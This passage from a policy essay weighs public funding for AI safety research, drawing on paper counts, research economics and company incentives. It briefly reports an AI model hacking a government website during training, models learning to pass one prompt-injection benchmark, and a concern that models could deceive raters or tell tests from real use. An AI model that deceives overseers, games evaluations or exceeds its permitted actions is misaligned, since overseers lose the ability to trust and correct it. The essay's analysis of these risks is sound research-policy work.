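*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how far AI research addresses harm to Black communities, gives a much larger count. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts, and 2,182 counted as safety research. The number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of each year's papers. The narrow definition left out general work on reliability. The sorting was also imperfect. When a second model disagreed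 with the first, a human reader sided with the first on 73% of the disputed labels.

*Shallow Review* covers blog posts and preprints as well as conference papers. According to its *Methodology* page, the team collected about 3,300 links from the year to November 2025, kept roughly 800 and sorted them into about 70 research agendas.

| Line of work | Delaney and colleagues (company papers) | Silva (conference papers) | *Shallow Review* (all outputs) |
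|---|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | 31 of 80 | 398 of 2,182 | 18 |
| Interpretability | 19 of 80 | 761 of 2,182 | about 200 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 9 of 80 | 11 of 2,182 | 22 |
| Formal guarantees and safety by design | 2 of 80 | no category | 5 |

The categories only roughly match, and the figures for *Shallow Review* are sums over several agendas, so some items may be counted twice. Even so, interpretability is a large part of every count and formal guarantees a tiny one. Evaluation looks minor at the conferences, perhaps because companies and government institutes report much of it in their own documents.

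Classifying whole topics as primary or not doesn't give a reliable share of primary research, because the result depends on how one classifies interpretability. If only the theory of AI agents and the search for ways to supervise models more capable than their supervisors count as primary, the share is about 7% by Silva's figures. Adding interpretability raises it to 42%, but the history of sparse autoencoders suggests that interpretability contains a good deal of both primary research and refinement.

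Other topics are just as mixed. Delaney and colleagues' largest category, better use of human feedback, includes both small improvements to RLHF and debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. The researchers considered debate too undeveloped to help with the systems of the time.

Counting papers also distorts the picture in two opposite ways. First, companies publish little of their refinement work. *Shallow Review* estimates that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly in the teams that prepare models for release, work on what it calls iterative alignment, the repeated adjustment of models by training on their outputs. That agenda has only 18 listed research outputs. The forum estimate of about 600 technical safety workers in the whole field probably left out most of these staff. If it left out all of them, they would make up around 45% of a combined total of 1,100. That share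 rests on two very rough guesses and doesn't count any refinement by the other 600.

The second distortion has the opposite effect. Surveys can miss the earliest exploratory work because it often produces nothing they can list. *Shallow Review* acknowledges that it mostly captured problems clear enough for someone to write a paper about. Its team spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter found that one entry listed three outputs under titles that did not exist.

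For funding decisions, the effort spent on each kind of research matters more than the number of papers. Refinement probably takes up a larger share of that effort than the published record suggests, but AI companies' own staff do most of the refinement. Among researchers who might apply for a public grant, the share of primary research could be a good deal higher than in the field as a whole.

Properly measuring how much safety research is primary would be quite feasible. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* already includes 1,780 safety papers, which one of its authors sorted by the risks and remedies they address. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a plan to draw a random sample of at least 30 papers from four areas and have two people code each one for its standards of evidence, though its pilot covers only ten papers and has a single coder.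 Researchers could use the same design to judge whether informed people would have disagreed beforehand about what each paper would find. The coders would have to guard against hindsight, since successful results often look obvious later.

### Will refinement be enough?

The amount of primary research matters less if refining existing methods can keep AI systems safe. The argument that it can is based on a cycle. A model misbehaves, researchers build a test that measures the misbehaviour, and developers train against the test until the behaviour improves. The next model is somewhat more capable and fails in somewhat new ways, so the cycle starts again. On this view, nobody needs a theory of artificial minds, as long as failures appear while they are still small enough to fix.

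Chen and colleagues offer some of the strongest recent evidence for this view. Their agents reduced all ten faults, and the improvements mostly held up on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's usual safety training. After about 60 hours and with about 2,400 training examples, this version scored 65% on a test of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model.

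These results are less reassuring in detail. On flattery, the best method closed only about a quarter of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The choice of tests also mattered a great deal. When agents trained a model against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document hijack the model, it learned to pass that particular test. The agents closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark for the same fault, and they made the model worse on a third.

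More effort did not always make the models safer either. For deception, the method in the middle of the agents' ranking did as well in the simulated conversations as the one at the top. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether that reflects a limitation of the benchmarks, the small models or their own experiment, which covered only four methods for each of two faults.

Those who want new foundations accept that training can fix faults people can see and measure, but they worry about the faults people can't. Open Philanthropy argues that most of today's methods assume a model can't outwit the people who check it and is too short-sighted to pursue distant goals. If a model learns to deceive the people who rate it, RLHF stops working because it rewards successful deception. Tests also stop working if the model can tell them from real use. Researchers would then be basing further refinements on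 false information.

The charity therefore doubts that the remaining problems are ordinary engineering. It compares AI with nuclear power stations and orbital rockets, which people trust because of well-tested theory rather than trial and error, and it calls for fundamental research that would let people predict how a model will act in a new setting. The comparison somewhat overstates the role of theory, since rocket engineers have learned a lot from explosions. But losing a few unmanned rockets was tolerable, and the argument for fundamental research is strongest where the first failure might do too much damage for anyone to learn from it.

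Chen and colleagues concede part of this. Their agents need a benchmark score to improve, so they can do nothing about a fault that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to measure. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, which makes each round of trial and error slow. Chen and colleagues warn that safety could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

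An OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website during training, and the incident is consistent with both views. Someone who trusts iteration would say that developers now know about the behaviour and can test for it. A sceptic would answer that they discovered it only after the hack had happened.

The results of 2026 narrow the dispute but don't settle it. Refinement works, at least partly, on faults that people can already describe and measure in several different ways. There is much less evidence that it works on other faults, which by their nature make such evidence hard to get. These limits are a reason to look for alternatives, but they don't show that one is within reach, and none has yet delivered a guarantee for a large general-purpose model.

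In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues compared the two strategies directly by rerunning their search on two faults and rejecting any method that a language model did not rate as surprising. On power-seeking, the more novel method led to far safer behavior in the simulated conversations than the one from the ordinary search. On flattery, it did worse than the ordinary search's method and barely better than no training. Two runs are very little evidence, but the mixed result fits James March's account of exploration.

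Even funders who accept the case for new foundations also back work on existing models. Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 research areas in its call as favourites, and most of those involve testing or repairing current kinds of language models. It set a high bar for entirely new approaches to controlling superhuman AI, even though it thought that all the current ones might fail. Part of its explanation was that the list leaned towards subjects its grant evaluators already knew. A government that wanted to fund the most exploratory work would have to find people able to judge it.

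## Why do governments pay for research at all?

Governments paid for research to get better weapons, crops and medicines long before economists explained why they should. The Cato Institute (2020), an American think tank sceptical of state funding, traces the large modern budgets to war. Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research in the Second World War, feared that peace would break up his corps of government-funded scientists. In 1945 he wrote *Science, the Endless Frontier* to persuade Washington to keep paying them. He drew on Francis Bacon's 1605 argument that practical science rests on pure science, and that no individual can capture all the benefits of pure science.

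Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 expressed that idea in the terms of modern economics. Both were working with the RAND Corporation, an institute that did much of its research for the US Air Force.

### Nelson and Arrow

In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", Nelson considers a firm that pays for research when it expects to earn back more than it spends. If the firm could foresee the results and charge everyone who gained from them, it would do about as much research as society needed. With basic research it can do neither. In his example, Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some birds a weak strain. They fell ill but recovered, and they stayed healthy when he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them. He changed course to find out why, and the work contributed to immunology. A poultry farmer paying for research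 into a chicken disease could hardly have estimated beforehand what immunology would be worth.

A firm is more likely to profit from an unexpected discovery if it sells many kinds of products. Nelson observed that companies that supported basic research tended to have "their fingers in many pies". If a company had only one product, its unexpected discoveries would usually be useful to somebody else.

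Nelson came to think that he had still oversimplified the problem. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006), he wrote that both early papers treated uncertainty as if people could assign a probability to each outcome, when often nobody had imagined the path the research would take. For instance, William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and Shockley then had to work out what was wrong with the theory.

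Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) makes a more general argument. It treats all invention as the production of information and gives three reasons why markets handle information badly.

Governments pay for research partly because information is cheap to share. If someone discovers that a certain metal resists high heat, telling one more engineer costs almost nothing, so society gains most if everyone can use the discovery for free. But then the discoverer earns nothing from it. Any price high enough to reward her also keeps some people from using it.

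The second is that she would struggle to collect the price anyway. In principle, everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance would owe her something, as would any inventor who went on to test related metals and anyone who benefited from that inventor's discoveries. Arrow thought that a patent law able to track all this would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle". Selling the information directly is no easier, because a buyer can't judge its value until he has seen it, and by then he has it without paying.

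The third is risk. A homeowner can insure a house against fire, but only up to its value, since a larger policy would tempt the owner to burn it down. Insurance against failed research would similarly give researchers less reason to succeed. Investors can spread the risk by holding shares in many companies, but then managers no longer receive the full reward for good decisions. A large corporation with many small projects can insure itself to some extent, which Arrow called an imperfect solution. Risk remains part of the official case for public money. A review by the consultancy Frontier Economics for Britain's science department lists excessive caution and limited access to credit among the reasons firms may do too little research.

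Arrow concluded that private firms would underinvest in research and that the shortfall would be greater for more basic work. The output of basic research is mainly used in other research. This makes its value harder to predict, and it is harder to charge people for an idea that helped them have another idea than for one they built into a product.

He expected governments to have difficulty deciding how much research to buy and stopping researchers from wasting the money. To decide how much to buy, he thought, about the best they could do was estimate the returns on past research and adjust spending accordingly. He also cited his colleague Charles Hitch, who argued that government funders have their own bias against risky inventions.

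### A project that no firm would pay for

Suppose a research project costs 10 and would bring society benefits worth 50. A firm that paid for it would capture 15% of those benefits, or 7.5. It would lose 2.5, so it turns the project down, and society misses out on a net gain of 40.

A subsidy of slightly more than 2.5 would persuade the firm to do the research. Alternatively, the government could pay a university the full 10 and publish the results. Society would still be 40 better off, minus any damage from the extra taxes.

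Whether the firm would fund the project itself depends on the share of the benefits it captures. At 20%, it breaks even. *Why the Private Sector Under Invests in Innovation*, a University of Hawaii textbook chapter, cites various studies that found the original inventor receives between a third and a half of the total benefits. At one third, the firm would collect 16.7 and pay for the project itself, so a grant would fund nothing new. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the benefits of their innovations, which would give the firm 1.

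Firms do a lot of research even though they capture little of its benefit. An online essay, *R&D is a Huge Externality*, puts private spending on research and development at $463 billion a year, compared with $138 billion from the public sector. A small share of a very large benefit can still cover the cost. If a project costs 10 and brings benefits worth 1,000, a firm that captures 2% earns 20 and goes ahead. Markets neglect projects that are worth several times their cost to society but not enough to the firm, and a high level of private spending doesn't show how many of those there are.

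### Research between rivals

Some of the benefit that a firm fails to capture goes to its competitors. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, built a small model of this that economists still use. Two firms sell the same product. Each first decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. If together they produce Q units, the price is a − bQ. Firm i's cost for each unit is

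A − xᵢ − βxⱼ

where A is the cost before any research, xᵢ is the firm's own research, xⱼ is its rival's, and β is the fraction of the rival's research that leaks out. If β is 0, nothing leaks. If it is 1, each firm gains as much from its rival's research as from its own. Research itself costs γx²/2, so each further unit of it is more expensive than the last.

Once the research is done, each firm picks the most profitable output given what the other produces. That output is

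qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

The factor (2β − 1) measures how a rival's research affects the firm. Research makes the rival a tougher competitor, which takes sales from the firm, but some of the research leaks and lowers the firm's costs. The two effects cancel out when β is one half. The rival's research hurts the firm when β is lower than that and helps it when β is higher.

Firms that decide separately ignore this effect on each other. Firms that plan their research together, while still competing for customers, take it into account. When β is above one half, they do more research than they would as rivals, because each counts the help it gives the other. When β is below one half, they do less, because each counts the harm. The amounts of research are

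separately: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

together: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

and they are equal when 2 − β = 1 + β, which again means that β is one half.

The table shows how much research each firm does with a small leak and with a large one, using a = 200, A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4.

| How the firms behave | β = 0.2 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| They decide everything separately | 11.4 | 7.6 |
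| They plan research together but compete for customers | 7.2 | 12.2 |
| They also set output together, as a monopoly would | 8.2 | 14.1 |
| Best for society | 18.3 | 37.8 |

With the larger leak, separate firms do a fifth of the research that would be best for society. They do more if they cooperate, and a monopoly does still more because it keeps more of the gain, though it also produces less and charges more. Even the monopoly does well under half of the ideal amount. The two firms now act as one, so no benefit leaks to a competitor, but customers still gain from lower costs, and the monopoly doesn't count their gain as its own.

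d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's 1990 erratum corrected the original article's ranking of outcomes for small leaks. When β, the measure of leakage, is 0.4 or less, firms that compete in both research and production come closest to the ideal amount of research. The erratum also links β to the kind of research. General, early-stage findings are harder to keep from rivals than the results of specific development work, so they should leak more. That is a reason to expect a larger shortfall in primary research, but it is an assumption about β. The model would give the same result for refinement that leaked as much.

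The model has only two firms, which can buy any amount of research. Real research often has a fixed upfront cost, which becomes harder to recover as more competitors share the market. Suppose a research project costs 40 and saves 1 on every unit produced. A single firm that makes 100 units would save 100, so it does the research. If five firms split the market equally and lower prices raise total sales to 120, each firm makes 24 units and would save only 24. None of them pays 40 for the research, although the industry as a whole would save 120. This happens even if every firm can keep its research secret.

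Arrow came to the opposite conclusion about competition because he assumed the inventor could license the invention to every firm in the industry. Suppose customers buy 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price, and each unit costs $60 to make. Competitive firms charge $60 and sell 40 units in total. An inventor who cuts the cost to $40 can charge them a royalty of $20 per unit and collect $800. A monopolist with the same original costs would already earn $400 by selling 20 units at $80. The invention would raise its profit to $900, from 30 units sold at $70, so it would gain only $500. Competition can therefore encourage research that a firm can license to a whole industry, though it discourages research that the firm can use only on its own output.

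Even an inventor with perfect licences has too little reason to attempt a major invention. In the same market, an inventor who cuts the cost to 10 earns the most, 2,025, by letting the price fall to 55. But customers then gain about 212 that she can't charge for. With the smaller invention, the price stayed at 60 and she kept the entire gain. Arrow tentatively suggested that this biases private research against major inventions.

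### How large is the gap?

A company's research can help other firms that use similar technology and hurt firms that sell to the same customers. If the harm were larger, companies would be doing too much research, as in an arms race. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) compares the size of the two effects by measuring how close American firms were to each other in what they patented and, separately, in the industries where they made their sales. Two firms can use the same technology without sharing customers, so the effects can be told apart.

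A boom could make all the firms in an area do more research and become more productive, which would look like a spillover. To address this, Bloom and his colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others. In their sample of 705 firms from the early 1980s to 2001, knowledge spillovers clearly outweighed lost sales, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm.

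Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They estimated that the return on an extra dollar of research is 58% for society as a whole and 14% for the firm that paid for it. The firm's return is about a quarter of society's, but its true share of the new value is probably smaller, since part of its return is business taken from competitors.

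These estimates cover publicly listed companies that hold patents, and they combine all kinds of research. They are based on market value, patents, productivity and research spending, none of which would capture the benefit if safety research prevented a crime against a stranger. The estimates support the general case for subsidy but give little idea of how large the gap is for AI safety.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) examines what public money produces, using grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Panels of scientists score grant applications by field, while institutes devoted to particular diseases pay for them, starting with the best-ranked and stopping when the money runs out. An application can miss out because its competitors happened to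 be strong, so some areas of research get more money than others of similar quality. The paper compares such areas and traces the funded work to later patents by drug and biotechnology companies.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 private patents, or 2.7 in the version published in 2019, so each additional patent cost the public about $4 million. It is hard to establish whether the patents were worth that much, but the funding did produce inventions at companies that had not paid for the research. About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, much as Nelson would have predicted.

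Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied the large postwar changes in the research budgets of five American agencies, excluding those that responded to the state of the economy. They found that business productivity eventually rose after increases in non-defence research. The first version of their paper, from 2023, implied returns of 150 to 300%, and a 2024 revision lowered the range to about 140 to 210%. They found no comparably clear effect for defence research. The National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, cites the study in support of public research.

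A return of 200% would mean that a dollar of research adds two dollars to the economy every year. That is high enough to warrant some caution, especially since the study relies on only a few budget changes and on effects that take many years to appear.

Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers reached a lower figure using a different method. They compared US research spending with US economic growth. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a country that spends 2.5% of its income on research and is permanently 1.5% richer as a result gains the equivalent of 30% of a year's income, or twelve times the cost. This calculation attributes all growth to research, so Jones and Summers lowered the estimate to account for delays, investment in equipment and learning on the job. They also adjusted for benefits that growth figures miss, such as better health. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, reports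 that their final estimate was a social gain of about $5 for every dollar spent.

The estimates vary widely, and Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) finds little consensus on how large the benefits are or how to measure the spillovers. By all of these estimates, research is worth more to society than it costs. But they are averages over past work, so a funder can't tell from them whether the next project is worth having.

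### The case against the state

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, made the best-known case against public funding in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996). Much of it is historical. Britain led the Industrial Revolution with hardly any state support for science, while France, whose government paid for academies and engineering schools, lagged behind. The United States became the richest industrial country decades before Washington began paying for much basic research. Kealey often cites a 2003 OECD study that linked faster economic growth to research by businesses but not by public bodies.

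His theoretical objection is that copying is expensive. A firm can't use a discovery unless it employs people who understand it, and those people are usually doing similar research themselves. In 1981 Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues looked at 48 new products and found that imitating one cost, on average, about 65% of what it had cost to develop. At that cost, a competitor gets far less for free than Arrow's argument suggests. Kealey adds that public money displaces private money, a claim that needs separate evidence.

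The history is weaker evidence than it seems. Early industry depended more on skilled craftsmen than on science, so we can learn little from Britain's success about industries that do depend on science. America also had some public funding, since the federal government supported agricultural research stations from 1887. Most importantly, we can't observe what would have happened in the nineteenth century if governments had spent more on science. The NIH study is better evidence because it compares similar areas of research that received different amounts of money. The OECD study is also limited, because much public research is for health or defence, where success may not show up as growth.

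Mansfield's finding deserves more weight, but it concerns finished products, which an imitator had to design, build and test for itself, and sometimes get approved. A published training method costs much less to copy. Even when copying is expensive, the expense reduces only the benefit to competitors. Customers still gain from better and cheaper products, and that gain accounts for much of the shortfall in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model.

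The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg raised a different difficulty in his 1990 article "Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (With Their Own Money)?" If firms can't profit from basic research, they shouldn't pay for it, but some do.

Firms often do basic research without having planned to. In the early 1930s, Bell Laboratories asked Karl Jansky to find the source of the static that interfered with transatlantic telephone calls. He discovered that some of it came from the Milky Way, which led to radio astronomy. Firms also do basic research so that they can follow what outsiders discover, which Rosenberg compared to buying a ticket of admission to an information network. A firm can also profit from making a discovery first, even if everyone else catches up later.

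Most of this is consistent with Nelson's theory. Rosenberg himself noted that a small number of large firms did most of the private basic research, and these are the firms with the most lines of business. Bell Laboratories belonged to AT&T, which had a near monopoly on American telephones and could expect to use almost anything it learned about them. Nelson even argued that private basic research is a sign that there should be more of it. A company stops when the next project would only just pay for itself, though that project would still be worth more to society than it costs. The argument assumes that public and private laboratories do the same kind of research at the same cost, and Nelson acknowledged that they don't.

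If Rosenberg is right that firms do research partly to keep up with science elsewhere, public research may also give them more reason to do their own. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies report on computing research, makes a similar point in a chapter on the economics of public subsidies for research in general. It accepts serious theoretical objections to public funding but emphasises that open, exploratory research guides companies' applied work and makes it more productive.

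Rosenberg's examples do undermine the simpler belief that no firm will pay for basic research. Jansky's employer paid for his research because it wanted to improve its telephone service.

### Is primary research the part that firms neglect?

Some evidence suggests that the gap is largest for basic research. "Back to Basics" (2021), by Ufuk Akcigit, Douglas Hanley and Nicolas Serrano-Velarde, combines data on French firms with a model of the whole economy. Firms that operated in more industries put more of their research money into basic work, which fits Nelson's remark about pies. The paper also estimates that basic discoveries have larger spillovers than applied ones, because they are useful in many industries. A uniform subsidy for all research can therefore worsen the shortage of basic research, because most of the money goes to applied research, which firms already have good reason to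 do, and draws resources away from basic work. This is the strongest support for Trout's focus on primary research, though the size of the effect depends on how the model assumes that discoveries spread.

However, when three of the researchers behind the NIH study examined individual grants in 2017, they found no significant difference between basic and applied projects in how often they contributed to patents. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco points out that applied research also spills over when other firms copy an improved product or process. The companies in Lucking's sample spent most of their research money on development, as listed companies generally do, and the return to society was still four times the companies' own return.

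Basic findings can also be private property. In 1959 Nelson assumed that nobody could patent them, but he later admitted he was wrong. About a century ago, an American court upheld a patent on purified adrenaline because adrenaline never occurs in pure form in nature. Companies later patented isolated genes, until the Supreme Court restricted the practice in 2013. Nelson thinks such patents are bad for science because the owner can decide who builds on the discovery. But they let a firm profit from basic research, and an AI company that discovers something about its own models can do the same by keeping it secret.

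Exploratory research is more likely than other work to produce benefits that the company funding it can't capture, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose a company is considering two projects that each cost 10 and bring benefits worth 50. The first is an attempt to invent a new training method. It might not work, but the company could keep the method secret and use it in every product it sells, so it expects to capture 40% of the benefit, or 20. It would pay for that project itself, unless the risk put it off. The second is a routine series of tests for weapons knowledge, which mainly protects people who aren't the company's customers. If the company captures only 5% of the benefit, or 2.5, it won't run the tests. A grant programme open only to primary research would accept the first project, which doesn't need the money, and reject the second.

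A funder would therefore want to estimate, at least roughly, the total benefit and the share of it that the company could keep. Two signs on the checklist, broad use and a long way to a product, suggest that the company's share would be small. Uncertainty about the outcome is a much poorer guide to who will gain if the project succeeds.

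## Which safety research would AI companies fund anyway?

A company will pay for safety research if it makes customers more willing to buy. Trout's distinction between product accidents, which hurt a firm's customers, and non-product accidents, which hurt outsiders, is therefore a rough guide to what AI companies would fund without a grant. He also separates small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. For example, a chatbot causes a small product accident when it gives a customer bad advice, and a small non-product accident when it reproduces a stranger's copyrighted text.

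Trout's main example of profitable safety research is work on hallucination, where a model presents invented claims as fact. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a discount after his flight. This kind of unreliability makes banks slow to use AI in their core business, so a company that fixed it would gain a lot of customers. Trout has no doubt that AI companies put considerable effort into fixing it.

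Customers can only reward safety improvements they notice. A passenger who is told a false refund rule will find out, but no customer can tell whether a model has a one-in-a-million chance of helping somebody build a weapon. A company that halves that chance can't show customers the improvement, and it may wait years to learn whether the work made any difference.

Lawsuits after a disaster could ruin an AI company, which should give it some reason to be careful. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so one worth $10 billion has little more financial reason to prevent a $200 billion accident than a $20 billion one. Trout now thinks this limit matters less for the leading AI companies than he used to. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents.

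He puts more weight on the race between AI companies. A start-up that falls behind can lose its investors, but it may never face a lawsuit over a rare disaster. He draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm takes less care when poor sales are the most likely cause of bankruptcy and more care when liability is. The model also implies that an AI company could become very careful if its managers came to see an accident as the most likely cause of its failure.

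Some safety research that an AI company does for its customers also protects other people. If a criminal hijacks a coding assistant, both the customer and the customer's own users can suffer, so a defence against hijacking protects both.

### What InstructGPT taught the companies

OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, is the standard example of safety training that paid for itself. Testers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. On tasks that required using only a given text, such as summarising an article, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

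No company would need a grant to do more of this training, which also took little computing. For the largest model, it took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. It lowered the model's scores on some standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training data.

The benefits to outsiders were much less clear. During training, OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness to the user first. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's. They acknowledged that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. Training that makes a model more useful to customers also makes it more useful to those who want to hurt someone, unless the company adds safeguards.

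### A model of who pays

OpenAI sold InstructGPT to businesses that built their own products on it, and many AI models still reach the public this way. Tsoy considers a provider that supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions, and asks how much each company would spend on safety. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly.

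The provider decides how much safety data to collect and then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Each firm can add safety data of its own before they all compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets how much accidents can add, *k* is the firm's own safety data and *n* is the provider's. The provider's data is less suited to each firm's business, so ρ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts it. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples help as much as 100 of the firm's own. β sets how quickly the cost of accidents falls as the data grows. If β is 1, doubling the effective amount of data halves that cost.

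A firm that invests in safety has fewer accidents and lower costs, so it can win customers from its rivals. The firm gains from their business, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch firms. Competing firms therefore collect more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Tsoy also compares the firms' choice with the amount that maximises market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus what consumers gain from their purchases. By that standard, firms do too much only if competition is strong enough. γ measures how similar the firms' products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five firms and β equal to 1, the formulas give these results.

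| Similarity of products (γ) | Safety data compared with the amount best for industry profit | Compared with the amount best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

The provider's safety work benefits every client at once, but the provider has to bargain for its share of the gain. If it keeps half, charges a flat subscription and ρ is 0.5, it collects only a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The clients would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each bargains separately.

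When the provider does too little safety work, the products are no less safe as long as the firms still collect their own data, because each firm makes up the difference. The industry wastes money, since five firms each do work that the provider could have done once. If a government subsidised the provider then, the firms would cut back their own efforts and accidents would stay the same. The subsidy would reduce accidents only if the provider were already doing all the safety work.

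Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider wouldn't help either, because the provider would raise its fees. New liability could increase safety spending, but it would also make the business less profitable, and Tsoy finds that either effect can be larger.

These results are theoretical and use no company data. The model assumes that companies use established methods, such as RLHF and adversarial training, and that more data reduces accidents at a predictable rate. These are the conditions in which companies are most likely to pay. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and the main welfare measure omits harm to consumers from accidents, though an appendix adds it. The model is therefore good evidence that market competition can lead companies to fund refinement aimed at product accidents, but it gives no reason to expect them to fund other safety research.

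### Do more capable models become safer anyway?

AI companies spend heavily on making models more capable. If more capable models are also safer, the companies are already paying for some safety improvements unintentionally. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* by checking whether the models that do best on general tests also do best on safety tests.

The researchers first built a single measure of capability from the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varied most between models. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation, which means a model that was good at one subject was usually good at the others. The models' capability scores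 ranged from 4.85 for a large Mixtral model down to −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues compared the ranking of the models with their ranking by capability. They arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

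| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% (MT-Bench), 62.1% (Chatbot Arena) |
| Knowing everyday moral rules | 82.2% (ETHICS) |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% (TruthfulQA) |
| Answering hard questions, used in research on supervising stronger models | 77.7% (GPQA), 88.8% (QuALITY) |
| Withstanding older text attacks, such as typos and misleading wording | 81.5% (ANLI), 65.5% (AdvGLUE), 45.8% (AdvGLUE++) |
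| Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives the right answer | 76.8% (BBQ, disambiguated) |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open | −37.3% (BBQ, ambiguous) |
| Other tests of bias | 75.6% (Winogender), 33.2% (Discrim-Eval), 28.5% (CrowS-Pairs) |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals | −31.4% (human-written), −42.8% (TAP), −28.4% (GCG) |
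| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% (MACHIAVELLI) |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% (Sycophancy) |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −87.5% (biology), −81.1% (chemistry), −86.0% (cyber) |

"Safetywashing" found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it studied mostly tracked general capability. Most of those scores also rose with the amount of computing used in training, so a company could improve them simply by building a bigger model. Results for image models were also mixed. General accuracy had a correlation of 97.9% with success on naturally confusing photographs, but −41.8% with resistance to small, deliberate changes in the pixels.

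How closely calibration appears to track a language model's accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure, adds calibration error to a penalty for uncertainty, and lower scores are better. On yes-or-no questions, a perfectly calibrated model scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if its confidence is always 70%, and about 0.01 if its confidence is always 99%. Neither model has any calibration error, so the difference is entirely due to knowledge. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with the accuracy of language models, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

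Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Companies can do this to look responsible, and well-known safety teams can do it by accident because people assume that whatever they publish is about safety. Researchers can also describe ordinary capability work as safety work to win grants. Public money would make that more tempting, so a funder could ask applicants how strongly the score they hope to improve correlates with general capability.

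### What the correlations show about funding

A high correlation between a model's general capability and its score on a safety benchmark is a reason to doubt that a project to raise that score needs a grant. For example, if every more capable model avoids more misconceptions, companies will probably deliver most of that improvement anyway.

A correlation between benchmark scores and general capability doesn't prove that companies would fund the safety research anyway, because a benchmark can differ from the danger it stands for. GPQA consists of very hard science questions, so capable models naturally do well on it. Researchers who study supervision use such questions to test whether a weaker judge can tell when a stronger model is right. If they keep the model the same and measure how much a technique helps the judge, the correlation across models has little bearing on their work. Ren and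 colleagues reply that researchers tend to drop such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular.

Rankings also don't show how good the models are in absolute terms. The best of 26 models may still give false answers too often for use in a hospital. As Ren and colleagues warn, one property can improve while the total danger grows, since the models that avoid more misconceptions also know more about making weapons.

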